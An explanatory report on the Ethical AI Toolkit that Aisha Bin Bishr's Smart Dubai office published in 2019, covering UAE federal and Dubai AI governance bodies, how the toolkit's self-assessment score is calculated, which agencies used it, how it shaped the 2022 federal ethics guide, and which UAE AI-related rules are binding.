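# Aisha Bin Bishr's Dubai AI ethics guidelines and the UAE's national approach to AI governance

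## Who governs AI in the UAE, and what Bin Bishr's office could decide

Aisha Bint Butti Bin Bishr is an Emirati technology official who ran Smart Dubai, the Dubai government's office for digital transformation, from 2015 to 2020. On 8 January 2019 her office published the Ethical AI Toolkit, a set of voluntary principles and guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI), with a questionnaire for organisations to score their own systems. Dubai is one of the seven emirates, or member states, of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so the toolkit was not national policy. It still matters nationally because the federal government was then finishing an AI strategy that contained no code of ethics, and federal officials later drew on Dubai's text when they wrote their own guidance.

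### The federation

Each emirate has its own ruler and government. The federal constitution assigns certain subjects to the federation, including defence, foreign affairs and the main civil and criminal legislation, and leaves the rest to the emirates. In practice, both levels make AI policy. Abu Dhabi, for example, has had its own Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council since January 2024, which plays an important part in regulating AI there, according to the law firm Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025). The financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi also have their own rules, and each has a data protection commissioner who works independently of the federal data law.

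The two levels share some of the same leaders. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum is vice president and prime minister of the UAE and also the ruler of Dubai. Official announcements usually specify the office in which he is acting. He created Smart Dubai as ruler of Dubai, and he chaired the federal cabinet that adopted the national AI strategy. The UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the ruler of Abu Dhabi, and he appointed new members to that emirate's AI council in that role in February 2025. A Dubai policy and a federal one can therefore come from the same leader, even when separate offices drafted them.

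### Smart Dubai and its director general

Smart Dubai began as the Dubai Smart City Office, which Sheikh Mohammed established by Law No. 29 of 2015. A companion decree made Bin Bishr its director general. Both took effect on 26 November 2015, according to Khaleej Times, and a further decree gave her a seat on the office's board. She had already worked in both the Dubai and federal governments. MBRF's biographical note *Dr Aisha Butti Bin Bishr* lists earlier posts as assistant director general of Sheikh Mohammed's Executive Office and assistant undersecretary in the federal Ministry of Labour.

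The 2015 law gave the office wide powers inside Dubai's government. It could write overall policies and strategic plans for information technology, supervise the "smart transformation" of public services, approve joint projects, run a central database and set performance indicators. Every Dubai government entity had to cooperate with it. Its power over legislation was weaker. It could propose amendments, while the chairman of Dubai's Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, could issue the resolutions that put the law into effect. Khaleej Times's list of the office's powers includes none to license, inspect or fine a private company, and none over another emirate. Bin Bishr could therefore have an ethics policy written for Dubai's departments and invite companies to follow it, but she could not require them to. The toolkit's voluntary form fits those limits, although a government with stronger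 powers might have chosen the same form in 2019, when few countries had AI laws.

Law No. 1 of 2020 renamed the office the Smart Dubai Department. Under the law, the department drafted plans and policies and submitted them to the Executive Council for approval, according to Gulf News' *Entity to facilitate Dubai's smart transformation*. Bin Bishr left that year. In June 2021, another law placed the department and the emirate's data, statistics and electronic security bodies under a new Dubai Digital Authority, now known as Digital Dubai. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law establishing Dubai Digital Authority* names Hamad Obaid Al Mansoori as the authority's director general. He had sat on Smart Dubai's board since 2015 and had run the federal telecommunications regulator.

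Bin Bishr's later public roles have been mainly in business. Forbes Middle East describes her as vice chairwoman of the property developer Emaar Development, a post she took up in December 2020, and as a leader of Shaffra, which sells metaverse services. A research park in Sharjah, the emirate next to Dubai, also lists her on its leadership pages.

### The minister, the AI Office and the AI Council

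The central federal figure is Omar Sultan Al Olama. Sheikh Mohammed appointed him Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence on 19 October 2017, days after the federal government announced its first AI strategy. He was 27, and the UAE presents him as the first minister in the world with this brief. INSEAD's *H.E. Omar Sultan Al Olama* describes his original task as improving government performance by investing in AI tools and applying them across sectors, which is a remit to promote AI rather than regulate it.

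In July 2020 the prime minister added the digital economy and remote work to Al Olama's responsibilities, and in 2023 Al Olama also became director general of the federal Prime Minister's Office. UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama* also lists him as deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation, chairman of the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy and vice chairman of a Dubai committee on future technology. So the federal minister had a role in Dubai's technology policy, just as Bin Bishr took part in federal policymaking.

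Until 2026, Al Olama worked through his small federal AI Office. Its job under the national strategy was to broker partnerships, help other ministries use AI in their projects, and train officials. It had no general power to approve or forbid AI systems.

Bin Bishr was Dubai's member of the federal AI Council, which the cabinet formed in March 2018. Gulf News' *UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence formed* lists the ten members: Al Olama as chair, one official from each of the seven emirates, the head of the telecommunications regulator and an official from the Prime Minister's Office. The first tasks the cabinet gave the council were to find government sectors where AI could be useful, recommend the infrastructure for it and bring AI into education; they did not include ethics.

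The council held its first meeting later that month. Khaleej Times' *UAE Council for AI holds its first meeting* reported that members discussed sound policies and legislation for AI, among other aims of the federal strategy. But Bin Bishr's statement afterwards, in Zawya's *Statements on the sidelines of the UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence*, was about putting AI to use. She said Smart Dubai had held 11 workshops for government entities, which produced 100 possible uses of AI, and that 30 of these had reached a trial or full project. She praised the meeting as a place for local departments to show each other their work. That makes the council a plausible channel between Dubai and the federal government, though her statement doesn't mention ethical guidelines passing through it.

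The council later took the name UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain, and the government renewed it with new members in 2021. Its official task by then was to propose policies to help AI research and speed up adoption.

### The National AI Strategy 2031

The document that was meant to tie these bodies together is the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. Its aim is to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031, and it has eight objectives:

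1. to earn the UAE a name as a destination for AI work;
2. to make priority industries more competitive by using AI in them;
3. to create good conditions for AI companies;
4. to bring AI into government services;
5. to attract and train workers;
6. to connect leading researchers with industry;
7. to supply the data and infrastructure for testing AI;
8. to secure strong governance and effective regulation.

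Most of this is economic policy, including the figure that officials and lawyers most often repeat from it, AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra growth. That figure is an upper limit under an extreme assumption, not a forecast for 2031. The strategy's analysts used national accounts data to calculate how much output would rise if each industry automated everything that current technology allowed, and arrived at AED 335 billion, or 26 per cent. The consultancy PwC had instead projected yearly productivity gains, and estimated that AI would contribute AED 353 billion to GDP by 2030. The strategy describes the closeness of the two figures as almost a coincidence.

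Objective 8 of the strategy, on governance, takes up two pages and contains three initiatives. Under the first, a national governance review, the AI Council was also to review how the country handles data management, ethics and cybersecurity, and to study foreign legislation and the global risks of AI. The strategy cites foreign models for such a body, including France's national committee on AI ethics. The council is also responsible for overseeing the whole strategy.

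The second initiative is a series of expert roundtables. In February 2018, more than 100 specialists met at the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai, to discuss how governments should handle AI. The AI Office was planning a second meeting for the 2019 summit with UNESCO, the OECD, the engineering association IEEE and the Council on Extended Intelligence. The working groups were to present their results to a panel of technology ministers.

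The third is an intergovernmental panel on AI. French President Emmanuel Macron had proposed one in March 2018, modeled on the UN's climate panel, and the UAE wanted to help found it. The panel was meant to help governments and companies understand AI's effects on society, as a basis for later regulation.

All three are ways of arriving at rules rather than rules themselves. Elsewhere in the strategy, the government promised that its pilot projects would take the country "beyond abstract statements to useable guidelines for values-driven AI", which it would then promote abroad. It also planned a "UAI Seal of Approval" for safe and ethical AI, with separate levels for the public sector, the private sector, institutions and products. Yet the strategy contains no list of ethical principles, no definition of fairness or transparency, and no criteria that a company would have to meet for the seal.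 It also doesn't mention Smart Dubai, whose staff were drafting practical guidelines of this kind in the same months.

### Which came first

"The UAE's AI strategy" can mean either the 2017 announcement or the full document the cabinet approved in 2019, so the order of events is easy to get wrong.

| Date | Level | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Federal | The government announces its first AI strategy; Al Olama becomes minister on 19 October |
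| March 2018 | Federal | The cabinet forms the AI Council, with Bin Bishr as Dubai's member |
| Late 2018 | Dubai | Bin Bishr describes a first draft of AI principles |
| Late 2018 | Federal | Officials write the text of the National AI Strategy 2031 |
| 8 January 2019 | Dubai | Smart Dubai publishes the Ethical AI Toolkit |
| 21 April 2019 | Federal | The cabinet adopts the National AI Strategy 2031 |

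Dubai Protocol's *UAE Cabinet adopts National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031* (2019) confirms the last date. The strategy itself is undated, so its date of writing is inferred from its text. It describes a 2018 summer camp and a pilot launched at the UN World Data Forum in October 2018 as past events, and the February 2019 summit as still to come.

Dubai published detailed ethics guidance more than three months before the federal cabinet adopted a strategy that only promised some. The Dubai toolkit can hardly have shaped that strategy, because federal officials had announced their AI policy first and had apparently finished most of the 2019 document before the toolkit came out. There is also little evidence that Smart Dubai was carrying out a federal plan. When Bin Bishr spoke about the draft at a Google conference in Amsterdam, she instead compared it with Google's principles. Corkery's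 *How Dubai is striving to ensure artificial intelligence is 'ethical'* quoted her as saying that it was "much aligned" with the seven AI principles the company had published that year.

Her remarks also help to date the work. SRTI Park's *H.E. Dr. Aisha Bint Butti Bin Bishr*, her profile at the Sharjah research park, credits her with an "AI Roadmap and Ethics" initiative in 2017. Work may well have begun then, but by her own account a team was still developing the principles in 2018. Most likely, two efforts ran side by side, under one prime minister and with Bin Bishr and Al Olama meeting on the same council. Ideas could have passed in either direction, and the dates alone cannot settle which.

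### The federal authority of 2026

On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed approved a federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports directly to the cabinet and has Al Olama as its chairman. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, it will propose national policies and legislation, lead the national AI strategy, manage government data and run digital services. It will also set standards and guidelines for AI and data, and make sure that federal entities comply with them. Al Olama's AI Office could advise other ministries but had no comparable mandate to enforce standards.

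The authority takes over three bodies: the AI Office, the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator, and the UAE Data Office. Their resources move with their functions, according to Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يعتمد إنشاء الهيئة الاتحادية للذكاء الاصطناعي والبيانات* (2026), so the AI Office has in effect become part of the authority. According to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), the Data Office never became fully operational, which left businesses unsure who was in charge of data protection. The law firm expects the authority to settle that question but says others remain open, such as who will oversee internet-connected devices.

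Officials did not mention the AI Council in the announcement. Al Olama's cabinet biography, which predates the authority, lists him as the council's chairman, and no decision to abolish it has come to light. Its position is awkward because the authority now leads the strategy that the council was supposed to oversee. The council is also easy to confuse with the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, the name Sheikh Mohammed gave to an existing committee of ministers in April 2026. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs that committee, which reviews federal policies and draft laws before they reach the cabinet. It also supervises a plan to move half of federal government operations within two years to "agentic" AI, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, as Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* explains.

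The authority changes less for Dubai than its title suggests. Its duty to secure compliance covers federal entities. Its role with the emirates is to align federal and local digital projects, and the announcement does not mention any power to overrule Digital Dubai or withdraw Dubai's guidance.

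## How the Dubai guidelines and their scoring tool work

The questionnaire in Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit turns an organisation's own answers into a percentage score for how well an AI system follows the guidelines. Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* lists three intended users of the toolkit: government bodies that buy or build AI, companies that supply it to the government or the public, and individuals interested in the subject.

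### How Smart Dubai made the toolkit

The toolkit came out of Dubai's AI Lab, which Smart Dubai had launched with IBM in 2017 to develop uses of AI in city services. Smart Dubai (2019) says it carried out a benchmarking exercise and then asked outside organisations for comments. It consulted the federal Telecommunications Regulatory Authority and six Dubai bodies: the Electronic Security Centre, the Health Authority, the Roads and Transport Authority (RTA), the Municipality, the Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) and the Land Department. The companies it named were Microsoft, IBM, Google, the telecoms operator Etisalat and the consultancy PwC.

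Nearly all of these had a direct interest in the result. The Dubai bodies would have to apply the guidelines to their own systems, and several of the companies sell AI. Their advice may well have made the text more practical, but Smart Dubai did not say in its announcement what they asked for or what changed as a result, so their influence is hard to judge.

Smart Dubai gave two main reasons for issuing guidance. Companies were each settling ethical questions in their own way, and some might hold back research because they did not know what governments would later require. Bin Bishr thought the field was too young for fixed rules. Two months after the launch, Andrew Collinge, an adviser to Smart Dubai, argued that international bodies and national governments are too remote from the places where people build and test AI services, while a city can learn from each project and revise its advice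 (Collinge, 2019). He thought the questionnaire was what set Dubai's work apart from other ethics codes, because the answers would show the office where developers needed help.

### Four principles, one of them worked out in detail

The Dubai AI Principles group twelve commitments under four headings, according to *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities*. Song, who works for Digital Dubai, wrote the study for a United Nations programme on smart cities.

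| Principle | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Make AI systems fair; make them accountable; make them transparent; make them as explainable as is technically possible |
| Security | Keep AI systems safe, secure and under human control; do not let them hurt, destroy or deceive people autonomously |
| Humanity | Give AI systems human values and make them benefit society; plan for a future of increasingly intelligent AI |
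| Inclusiveness | Govern AI through a global effort; share its benefits throughout society; promote human values, freedom and dignity; respect privacy |

The commitment to plan for increasingly intelligent AI is unusual for a city government, whose AI projects in 2019 were things like chatbots and demand forecasts. It is also among the vaguest commitments. Smart Dubai wrote detailed guidelines only for the ethics principle, so it gave no advice on who should draw up such a plan or how an organisation would show that it had kept a system under human control.

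The questionnaire has the same limit. Its sections on fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability cover four of the twelve commitments, but it has no section on security or privacy. A hospital could therefore score well on a system that handles patient records even though the tool never assessed how the system protects them.

The advice within the ethics principle is much more concrete. The federal government later adapted Dubai's guidelines for the whole country, and the UAE AI Office's *AI Ethics* (2022) illustrates their style. In one of its examples on fairness, a company screens job applicants with an AI tool trained on data about its current staff. Most of the staff come from one ethnic background, and the tool learns to filter people by name and nationality. The AI Office advises testing for such tendencies, and balancing the training data or using only the relevant fields.

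The basic rule on accountability is that the people who design, develop and deploy an AI system are responsible for its results, never the system itself. Organisations should also look for likely errors in advance and let people appeal against significant decisions. Transparency is about what an organisation discloses about its system, and explainability is about whether it can tell an affected person how the system reached a result. The qualification "as technically possible" matters for explainability because even the developers of some AI models cannot fully trace how the models produce an output.

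### Filling in the questionnaire

An organisation completes one assessment for each AI system, and can begin while the system is still an idea. Developers and operators can use the tool, and one organisation can be both. In the AI Office's example, a company that builds facial recognition software is the developer, and the border force that uses it to pick out suspicious travellers is the operator.

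The user first describes the system and what it is for. The federal definitions of AI exclude some automated services, such as a chatbot that picks from prewritten replies by fixed rules, but include a chatbot that adjusts how it treats customers based on past cases.

Next, the user classes the decisions that the system makes or supports. There are three classes, and the choice determines which guidelines apply:

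- A non-significant decision has little effect on anyone.
- A significant decision can seriously affect a person, as when a company makes an employee redundant. A large set of small decisions also counts if together they affect society. For example, a popular website's choice of what to show one visitor is trivial, but a bias in that choice would reach a great many people.
- A critical decision is a significant one with especially high stakes, such as a court's verdict in a case that carries a life sentence.

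These definitions and examples come from the federal guide. The organisation does the classification itself and has some incentive to choose a lower class, because fewer guidelines can then apply.

The user then rates the system's performance on each applicable guideline as "full", "partial", "none" or "not applicable". Smart Dubai distinguishes strong recommendations, which use "should", from moderate ones, which use "should consider". For example, under the federal text, operators *should* give people a way to challenge significant decisions and *should consider* doing so for non-significant ones.

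Each guideline comes with a list of possible remedies to tick and questions to answer, mainly to help the team think. Only the team's rating enters the formula. Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* cautions that the ticks and answers don't necessarily correspond to that rating, so a team could tick no remedies and still rate itself "full".

### How the tool calculates a score

Each rating earns points: 1 for "full", 0.7 for "partial" and 0 for "none". The tool multiplies the points by the guideline's weight, which is higher for a "should" than for a "should consider", and divides the total by the highest total possible:

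**score = sum of (weight × points) ÷ sum of weights**

On the results page, Smart Dubai describes a score above 70% as decent and one from 50% to 70% as moderate. It says an organisation scoring below 50% should do more before taking the project forward. The page also lists, as alerts, the numbers of any strongly recommended guidelines on which the organisation has taken no measures.

The office does not give the weights in its explanation of the formula, so this example uses illustrative weights of 2 for each "should" guideline and 1 for each "should consider" guideline. Suppose ten guidelines apply to a system. Six are "should" guidelines, of which the organisation fully meets four and ignores two. The other four are "should consider" guidelines, and the organisation fully meets them all.

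| Guidelines | Weight of each | Rating | Weighted points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 "should" | 2 | Full | 8 | 8 |
| 2 "should" | 2 | None | 0 | 4 |
| 4 "should consider" | 1 | Full | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | | 12 | 16 |

The organisation would score 12/16, or 75%, which is decent, and the page would show two alerts. If it had ignored two "should consider" guidelines instead, it would have scored 14/16, or 87.5%, with no alerts.

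In the first result, the organisation has a decent score, but Smart Dubai advises fixing the gaps that triggered the alerts before the project goes ahead. The two neglected guidelines might be the ones on biased data and on appeals, and high marks on other guidelines would offset both in the percentage. The alerts are therefore more informative than the score, but readers won't see them if the organisation publishes only its score.

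The 0.7 points given for a "partial" rating, against 1 for "full", are generous too. An organisation that rates itself "partial" on every guideline scores exactly 70% whatever the weights, which is the top of the "moderate" band. Raising a single guideline to "full" then moves the system into the "decent" band, even though the organisation has only partly followed all the others. If "partial" earned half a point, the same system would score just over 50%.

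"Not applicable" is harder to interpret. The user must explain the choice, and the guideline earns 0 points, as it would for "none". But Smart Dubai does not make clear whether the tool also removes that guideline's weight from the bottom of the fraction. Suppose one of the four "should" guidelines rated "full" in the example above did not apply. If its weight stayed in, the score would fall to 10/16, or 62.5%, which rates as moderate, and the organisation would lose marks over something irrelevant to its system. If the weight came out, the score would be 10/14, or about 71%, which rates as decent.

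Smart Dubai says that even a score of 100% means only that a system meets the minimum set of guidelines for its class of decision, not that it is fully ethical. It also says that the tool is for self-assessment only and that nobody will audit or check the results. The federal copy, in the UAE AI Office's *What is the self-assessment tool for?*, has the same disclaimer.

The federal text recommends external audits of AI systems that make critical decisions. But an operator could rate itself "full" on that guideline without anyone outside the organisation checking that an audit had happened.

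### Which organisations have used it

In the fullest count, Smart Dubai (2020) reported that organisations had applied the tool to 18 AI projects by 2 February 2020, about a year after the launch. Fifteen belonged to the RTA, which runs Dubai's public transport and roads. The AI Lab had developed the other three with government partners: a system to detect when emergency patients are getting worse, a school finder, and a customs system that rates the risk of declarations.

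The RTA was the first government body to adopt the toolkit, and it made its use compulsory for all its own AI systems. This is the clearest case of the voluntary guidance becoming a duty, which was possible because an agency's management can bind its own staff. Smart Dubai reported that the tool had helped the RTA find previously unnoticed ethical gaps, but it did not describe the gaps or what the RTA did about them, which weakens this as evidence of the tool's usefulness.

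Smart Dubai also counted 17,178 visits to its web pages on the guidelines in that first year. The visits show some public interest, but the number of projects assessed is a better measure of use, and 18 is small for a city that wanted to set a global standard.

DEWA, the city's power and water utility, assessed 13 systems, which scored 89.95% on average. Government of Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit* lists them. Several have little direct effect on individuals because they forecast demand or solar output, inspect panels, find leaks or control gas turbines. Others, including the virtual assistant Rammas, deal with customers, and one detects tampering, where a false alarm could do a customer real harm. DEWA did not publish a separate score for each system, so readers can't tell whether the more sensitive ones did worse.

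Under the formula, quite different sets of ratings could produce DEWA's average. If DEWA rated no guideline "none", then it fully met about two thirds of the guidelines, counted by weight, and partly met the rest, since 0.665 × 1 + 0.335 × 0.7 comes to 0.8995. If it rated no guideline "partial", then it fully met about 90% by weight and did nothing about the remaining 10%, and its results could include several alerts.

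DEWA also set its own minimum score, though the announcement does not include the figure. Staff have to look more closely at any project that scores below it. Like the RTA's rule, this requirement gives the score an internal consequence that Smart Dubai did not set.

Together the two announcements cover 31 projects, all from public bodies. Smart Dubai (2020) stated in a request for information to possible suppliers that Dubai Police had also formally adopted the tool, but did not say for how many systems. ITU's *Case study* notes that Smart Dubai had also designed its own chatbot, Rashid, to follow the guidelines. There seem to be no comparable figures for private companies, although they were among the intended users.

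### The advisory board and the plan for outside checks

Smart Dubai set up an AI Ethics Advisory Board to keep the toolkit up to date. Younus Al Nasser, Bin Bishr's assistant director general, chaired the board, which first met in March 2019. In announcing the meeting, Smart Dubai (2019) named eleven other members, including officials from DEWA, Dubai Police and the Electronic Security Centre, a researcher from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, an OECD expert, a lawyer, and executives from IBM, Microsoft and Google. The list has no consumer representative. Several members came from organisations that had commented on the draft, and IBM had also helped launch the lab that produced it.

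The board's job was to advise on how to apply AI ethics in Dubai and which policies might follow the voluntary guidelines. Its published remit does not include reviewing individual assessments or hearing complaints. In early 2020 the board discussed improvements to the guidelines, and Smart Dubai held sessions to find out how easy the questionnaire was to use.

The self-assessment tool could identify a weakness without helping anyone fix it. In its 2020 request for information, Smart Dubai asked about tools that could reduce the "red flags" the self-assessment raised. If a developer's results included a recommendation to explain a system better to consumers, Smart Dubai wanted to be able to offer software to help. It planned to use the replies to write a more detailed request for proposals.

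By 2021 the office, now Digital Dubai, wanted to go beyond its self-assessment tool, whose results nobody would check. Digital Dubai's *An update on our next steps towards safe and fair AI* describes a survey of AI use, a training course for officials that had come out of a board meeting, and three trials of AI assurance. Assurance, a term from accounting, means giving outsiders trustworthy evidence about how a system performs, for example through audits, technical standards or certificates. Digital Dubai presented the trials as a step beyond its existing toolkit and called audits integral to the digital economy.

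There is no public sign that the trials took place. Digital Dubai may have run them without publishing the results, or dropped the plan. The survey probably went ahead, because in March 2023 the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) published a study with Digital Dubai and Microsoft that used data from 2021 to 2023. According to Zawya's *MBRSG launches major report on advancing AI impact on the digital economy*, the study found that systems for managing AI ethics were "still not universally adopted" among Dubai government entities, so the RTA's approach had not become the norm four years after the launch.

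### Is the tool still in use?

The questionnaire's web page uses the name Digital Dubai, so someone updated it after the office changed its name in 2021. There is much less evidence that organisations still fill it in. In a study from 2023 or later, Song writes that the AI Lab uses the tool on all its projects, but the study's account of adoption closely follows the February 2020 announcement and has no newer figures. Song also says the tool measures an organisation's data, technical and organisational "readiness" for AI, which does not match the questionnaire.

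In its December 2024 *ISO 42001 AI policy*, Dubai Culture, the emirate's culture authority, commits to "the AI Ethics Guidelines", which could mean either Dubai's text or the federal one.

Digital Dubai has since moved on to other instruments. In April 2025 it launched an AI Policy for Government Entities, which sets a single framework for all Dubai departments (Government of Dubai Media Office, *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report*, 2025). A year later it published a method for planning AI projects, which it had already applied to more than 100 of its own systems (Government of Dubai Media Office, *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption*). This method sorts systems by whether staff or the public use them and by whether they act as agents or retrieve information, whereas the 2019 tool sorted them by how much their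 decisions could affect people. The announcements of the 2025 policy and the new method do not mention the toolkit.

The technology has changed as well. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's *Generative AI Adoption Amongst Dubai Government Employees* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 1,500 staff in at least 34 departments between October 2023 and October 2024. Respondents mostly used generative AI to draft emails, create content and help with research. A questionnaire that starts with the kind of decision a system makes is a poor fit for such work. Four in ten respondents did not know of any guidelines on using AI ethically in their jobs.

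The toolkit is probably still available but no longer central to Dubai's AI policy. In 2019, Collinge was already wondering whether his colleagues would still be "fixating" on it in three years, and he suggested that other policy instruments might work better.

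## How Dubai's guidance became federal guidance, and which rules are binding

Bin Bishr presented the toolkit as a first step towards regulation. According to Smart Dubai, she said at the January 2019 launch that governments, companies and non-governmental organisations already agreed that AI needed regulation, but that the field was not mature enough for fixed rules. In the meantime, she said, organisations needed guidance, and regulators needed to start learning how to oversee the technology without stifling it. In a Smart Dubai (2020) announcement a year later, she added that clear guidelines would "prevent a fragmented approach to ethics". Her assistant director general, Younus Al Nasser, said in the same announcement that the aim was to stop every organisation from setting its own rules. He hoped governments would one day use the guidelines as a "blueprint" for AI laws.

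This argument's weak point is that a field too young for fixed rules may also be too young for useful shared guidance. Her adviser Collinge came close to conceding this in 2019. He wrote that some critics thought AI ethics principles were too broad to mean much, and wanted governments to train officials to use good judgement alongside AI instead. Smart Dubai did "not necessarily disagree", and he saw no clear path to harder regulation. The criticism fits the toolkit's four headings better than its detailed guidelines. "Make AI systems fair" could mean almost anything, but one can check whether a bank gives customers a way to appeal.

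*Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Cities Today article about Smart Dubai's work, asks whether researchers might develop a superintelligent machine that people can no longer understand or control. It considers AI that surpasses the human brain still too far off to be the main concern. It is unclear who wrote the article, so the passage is not good evidence of Bin Bishr's own view.

### From Dubai's text to the federal guide

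The federal AI Office's guide, *AI Ethics: Principles and Guidelines*, is dated December 2022, almost four years after Dubai's toolkit. According to Song, the AI Office produced it with Dubai's AI Lab and "with reference to" Dubai's guidelines. Song's employer, Digital Dubai, has an interest in taking the credit, but the wording of the federal documents supports Song's account.

In January 2019, Al Nasser described the goal as "widespread agreement and adoption of commonly-agreed policies" on ethical AI, "not just in Dubai but around the world". The UAE AI Office states the same goal in almost the same words, but replaces the phrase about Dubai with "nationally and around the world". It also repeats Smart Dubai's hope for a "universal, practical and applicable framework".

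Another clue is in a footnote, where the AI Office cites an online Oxford dictionary for its definition of bias and gives 4 October 2018 as the date it consulted the dictionary. That was four years before the guide came out, but during the months when Smart Dubai was drafting its principles.

The questionnaires are even more similar. Song's one-sentence description of Dubai's self-assessment tool and the UAE AI Office's description of the federal one are identical except for the last few words, which name the guidelines each tool uses.

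Much of the federal guide came from Dubai, but a reader could not learn this from the guide alone. Its bibliography of about 30 entries leaves out Dubai's guidelines but includes Google's AI principles, a Singaporean discussion paper and several British parliamentary reports.

### What the AI Office kept, added and dropped

| Subject | Dubai, 2019 | Federal guide, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability | Detailed guidelines | Detailed guidelines |
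| Safety and human control | Broad commitment | Guidelines, including a way for designated people to override a system |
| Privacy | Broad commitment | Guidelines on consent, access to data and impact assessments |
| Technical robustness | No separate commitment | Guidelines on attacks, fallback plans and reproducible results |
| Environment | No commitment | Guidelines on energy use and carbon emissions |
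| Lethal force | Broad commitment that AI should not hurt people autonomously | People, not AI systems, should make decisions on lethal force |
| Increasingly intelligent AI | Commitment to plan for it | No equivalent |

The AI Office kept the core of Dubai's approach, including the classes of decision, appeals against significant decisions and external audits for critical ones. Operators should consider having appeals heard by a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. They could also set up a "crowd challenge", in which enough complaints trigger an investigation of the whole decision-making process. Operators should consider publishing the audit results for a critical decision if the public has an interest in it.

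Some additions fill gaps in Smart Dubai's guidance with practical advice on privacy and human control. For example, the AI Office recommends that organisations decide who may see personal data and under what conditions, and check that users can withdraw their consent. The principle on the environment is new. Under it, developers should consider using smaller models and running them at times and places where generating electricity emits less carbon.

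The guide is less consistent on life-and-death decisions. The AI Office writes in the chapter on human-centred AI that nobody should delegate decisions about "lethal force, life and death" to AI systems, but in the chapter on accountability it asks only that a human operator further validate and verify such decisions. A military commander who checked a target chosen by an AI system could meet the second standard but might well break the first.

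The federal guidance dropped Dubai's commitment to plan for increasingly intelligent AI. The closest federal equivalents are a statement that humanity should keep the power to govern itself, with AI assisting, and advice that people should always be able to shut down a harmful system in extreme cases. Both concern control over AI systems in general rather than preparation for much more capable ones. The AI Office does not explain the omission. The commitment offered little practical advice, but it was the only item in the toolkit about AI more advanced than that of its time.

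The federal guide is voluntary, like Dubai's. The AI Office describes it as non-binding and lets each sector adapt it. In 2022 the office was working on guidelines for how federal bodies buy AI. These could have given the ethics advice more force, because a supplier that ignored a buyer's conditions could lose the contract.

### Later guidance

In June 2024, the federal government issued its next general statement on AI ethics, *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which lists twelve principles. Several also appear in Dubai's toolkit, including privacy, transparency, human oversight and the avoidance of bias. Others are broader, such as "technological excellence" and "peaceful coexistence with AI". Another is a commitment to follow treaties and existing laws, which organisations already had to do.

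The charter applies to both the public and private sectors but has no penalties. Alnuaimi, a specialist quoted in Aletihad (2026), calls it non-binding but a "national ethical reference point". The Directors' Institute argues that it still matters because it affects which AI tools government buyers approve. That is plausible because the state is a large customer, though the institute's article gives no example of a supplier losing a contract over the charter.

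In October 2024, the cabinet approved a policy on the UAE's international stance on AI. The policy states the country's position abroad and creates no obvious duties for companies at home. UAE officials have since signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI, with officials from the United States, Britain, India, Japan and other countries, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026).

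Digital Dubai's 2025 AI Policy for Government Entities is written for the emirate's own departments, which have to follow their government's instructions. It may therefore bind officials in practice, as the transport authority's rule on using the toolkit did, but it is not a law that a customer could rely on against a private company. The Dubai Electronic Security Centre, which protects the government's information systems, also has an AI security policy. That policy's legal force is unclear, especially for companies that do not work for the government.

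### Binding rules

No law covers AI in general. The binding rules come from laws on particular subjects and differ between the mainland and the financial free zones.

Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 on the Protection of Personal Data is the main federal data law on the UAE mainland and has been in force since January 2022. It covers AI systems that process personal data, and its text lets people object to some automated decisions about them. But by June 2026 the government had not issued the implementing regulations. According to Morgan Lewis, these are needed to put the law's main concepts into practice, including people's rights over their data and the rules on reporting breaches. The law is binding, but without those regulations or a clear regulator, a company that breaks it runs little immediate risk of a penalty.

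**Personal data in the free zones.** The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market both regulate AI by amending their data protection laws, according to White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker UAE*. The DIFC introduced Regulation 10 in late 2023. Taha's *AI Regulation In The DIFC* (2026) describes it as covering personal data processed by "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". Morgan Lewis reports that the data protection commissioners in both zones issue decisions and impose sanctions.

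Dubai's Law No. 9 of 2023 requires operators of autonomous vehicles to hold a licence, even in the free zones, according to Managing IP's *AI regulation in the UAE*. The rule is narrow, but it lets officials keep an unlicensed system out of use, a power Bin Bishr's office never had over AI. The emirate of Ras Al Khaimah has since passed its own law on autonomous vehicles, according to Thomson Reuters' *Key Legal Updates in the UAE* (2026).

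**Online crime.** The federal cybercrime law of 2021 does not mention AI, but the law firm HSF Kramer notes that it covers all electronic information systems. Someone who uses AI to commit an offence under that law can therefore face the same criminal penalties as someone who uses other software.

| Instrument | Issuer | Who has to follow it | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics guide, 2022 | Federal AI Office | Nobody | None |
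| AI charter, 2024 | Federal government | Nobody | None |
| AI Policy for Government Entities, 2025 | Digital Dubai | Dubai departments, as an internal policy | A matter for the government's own management |
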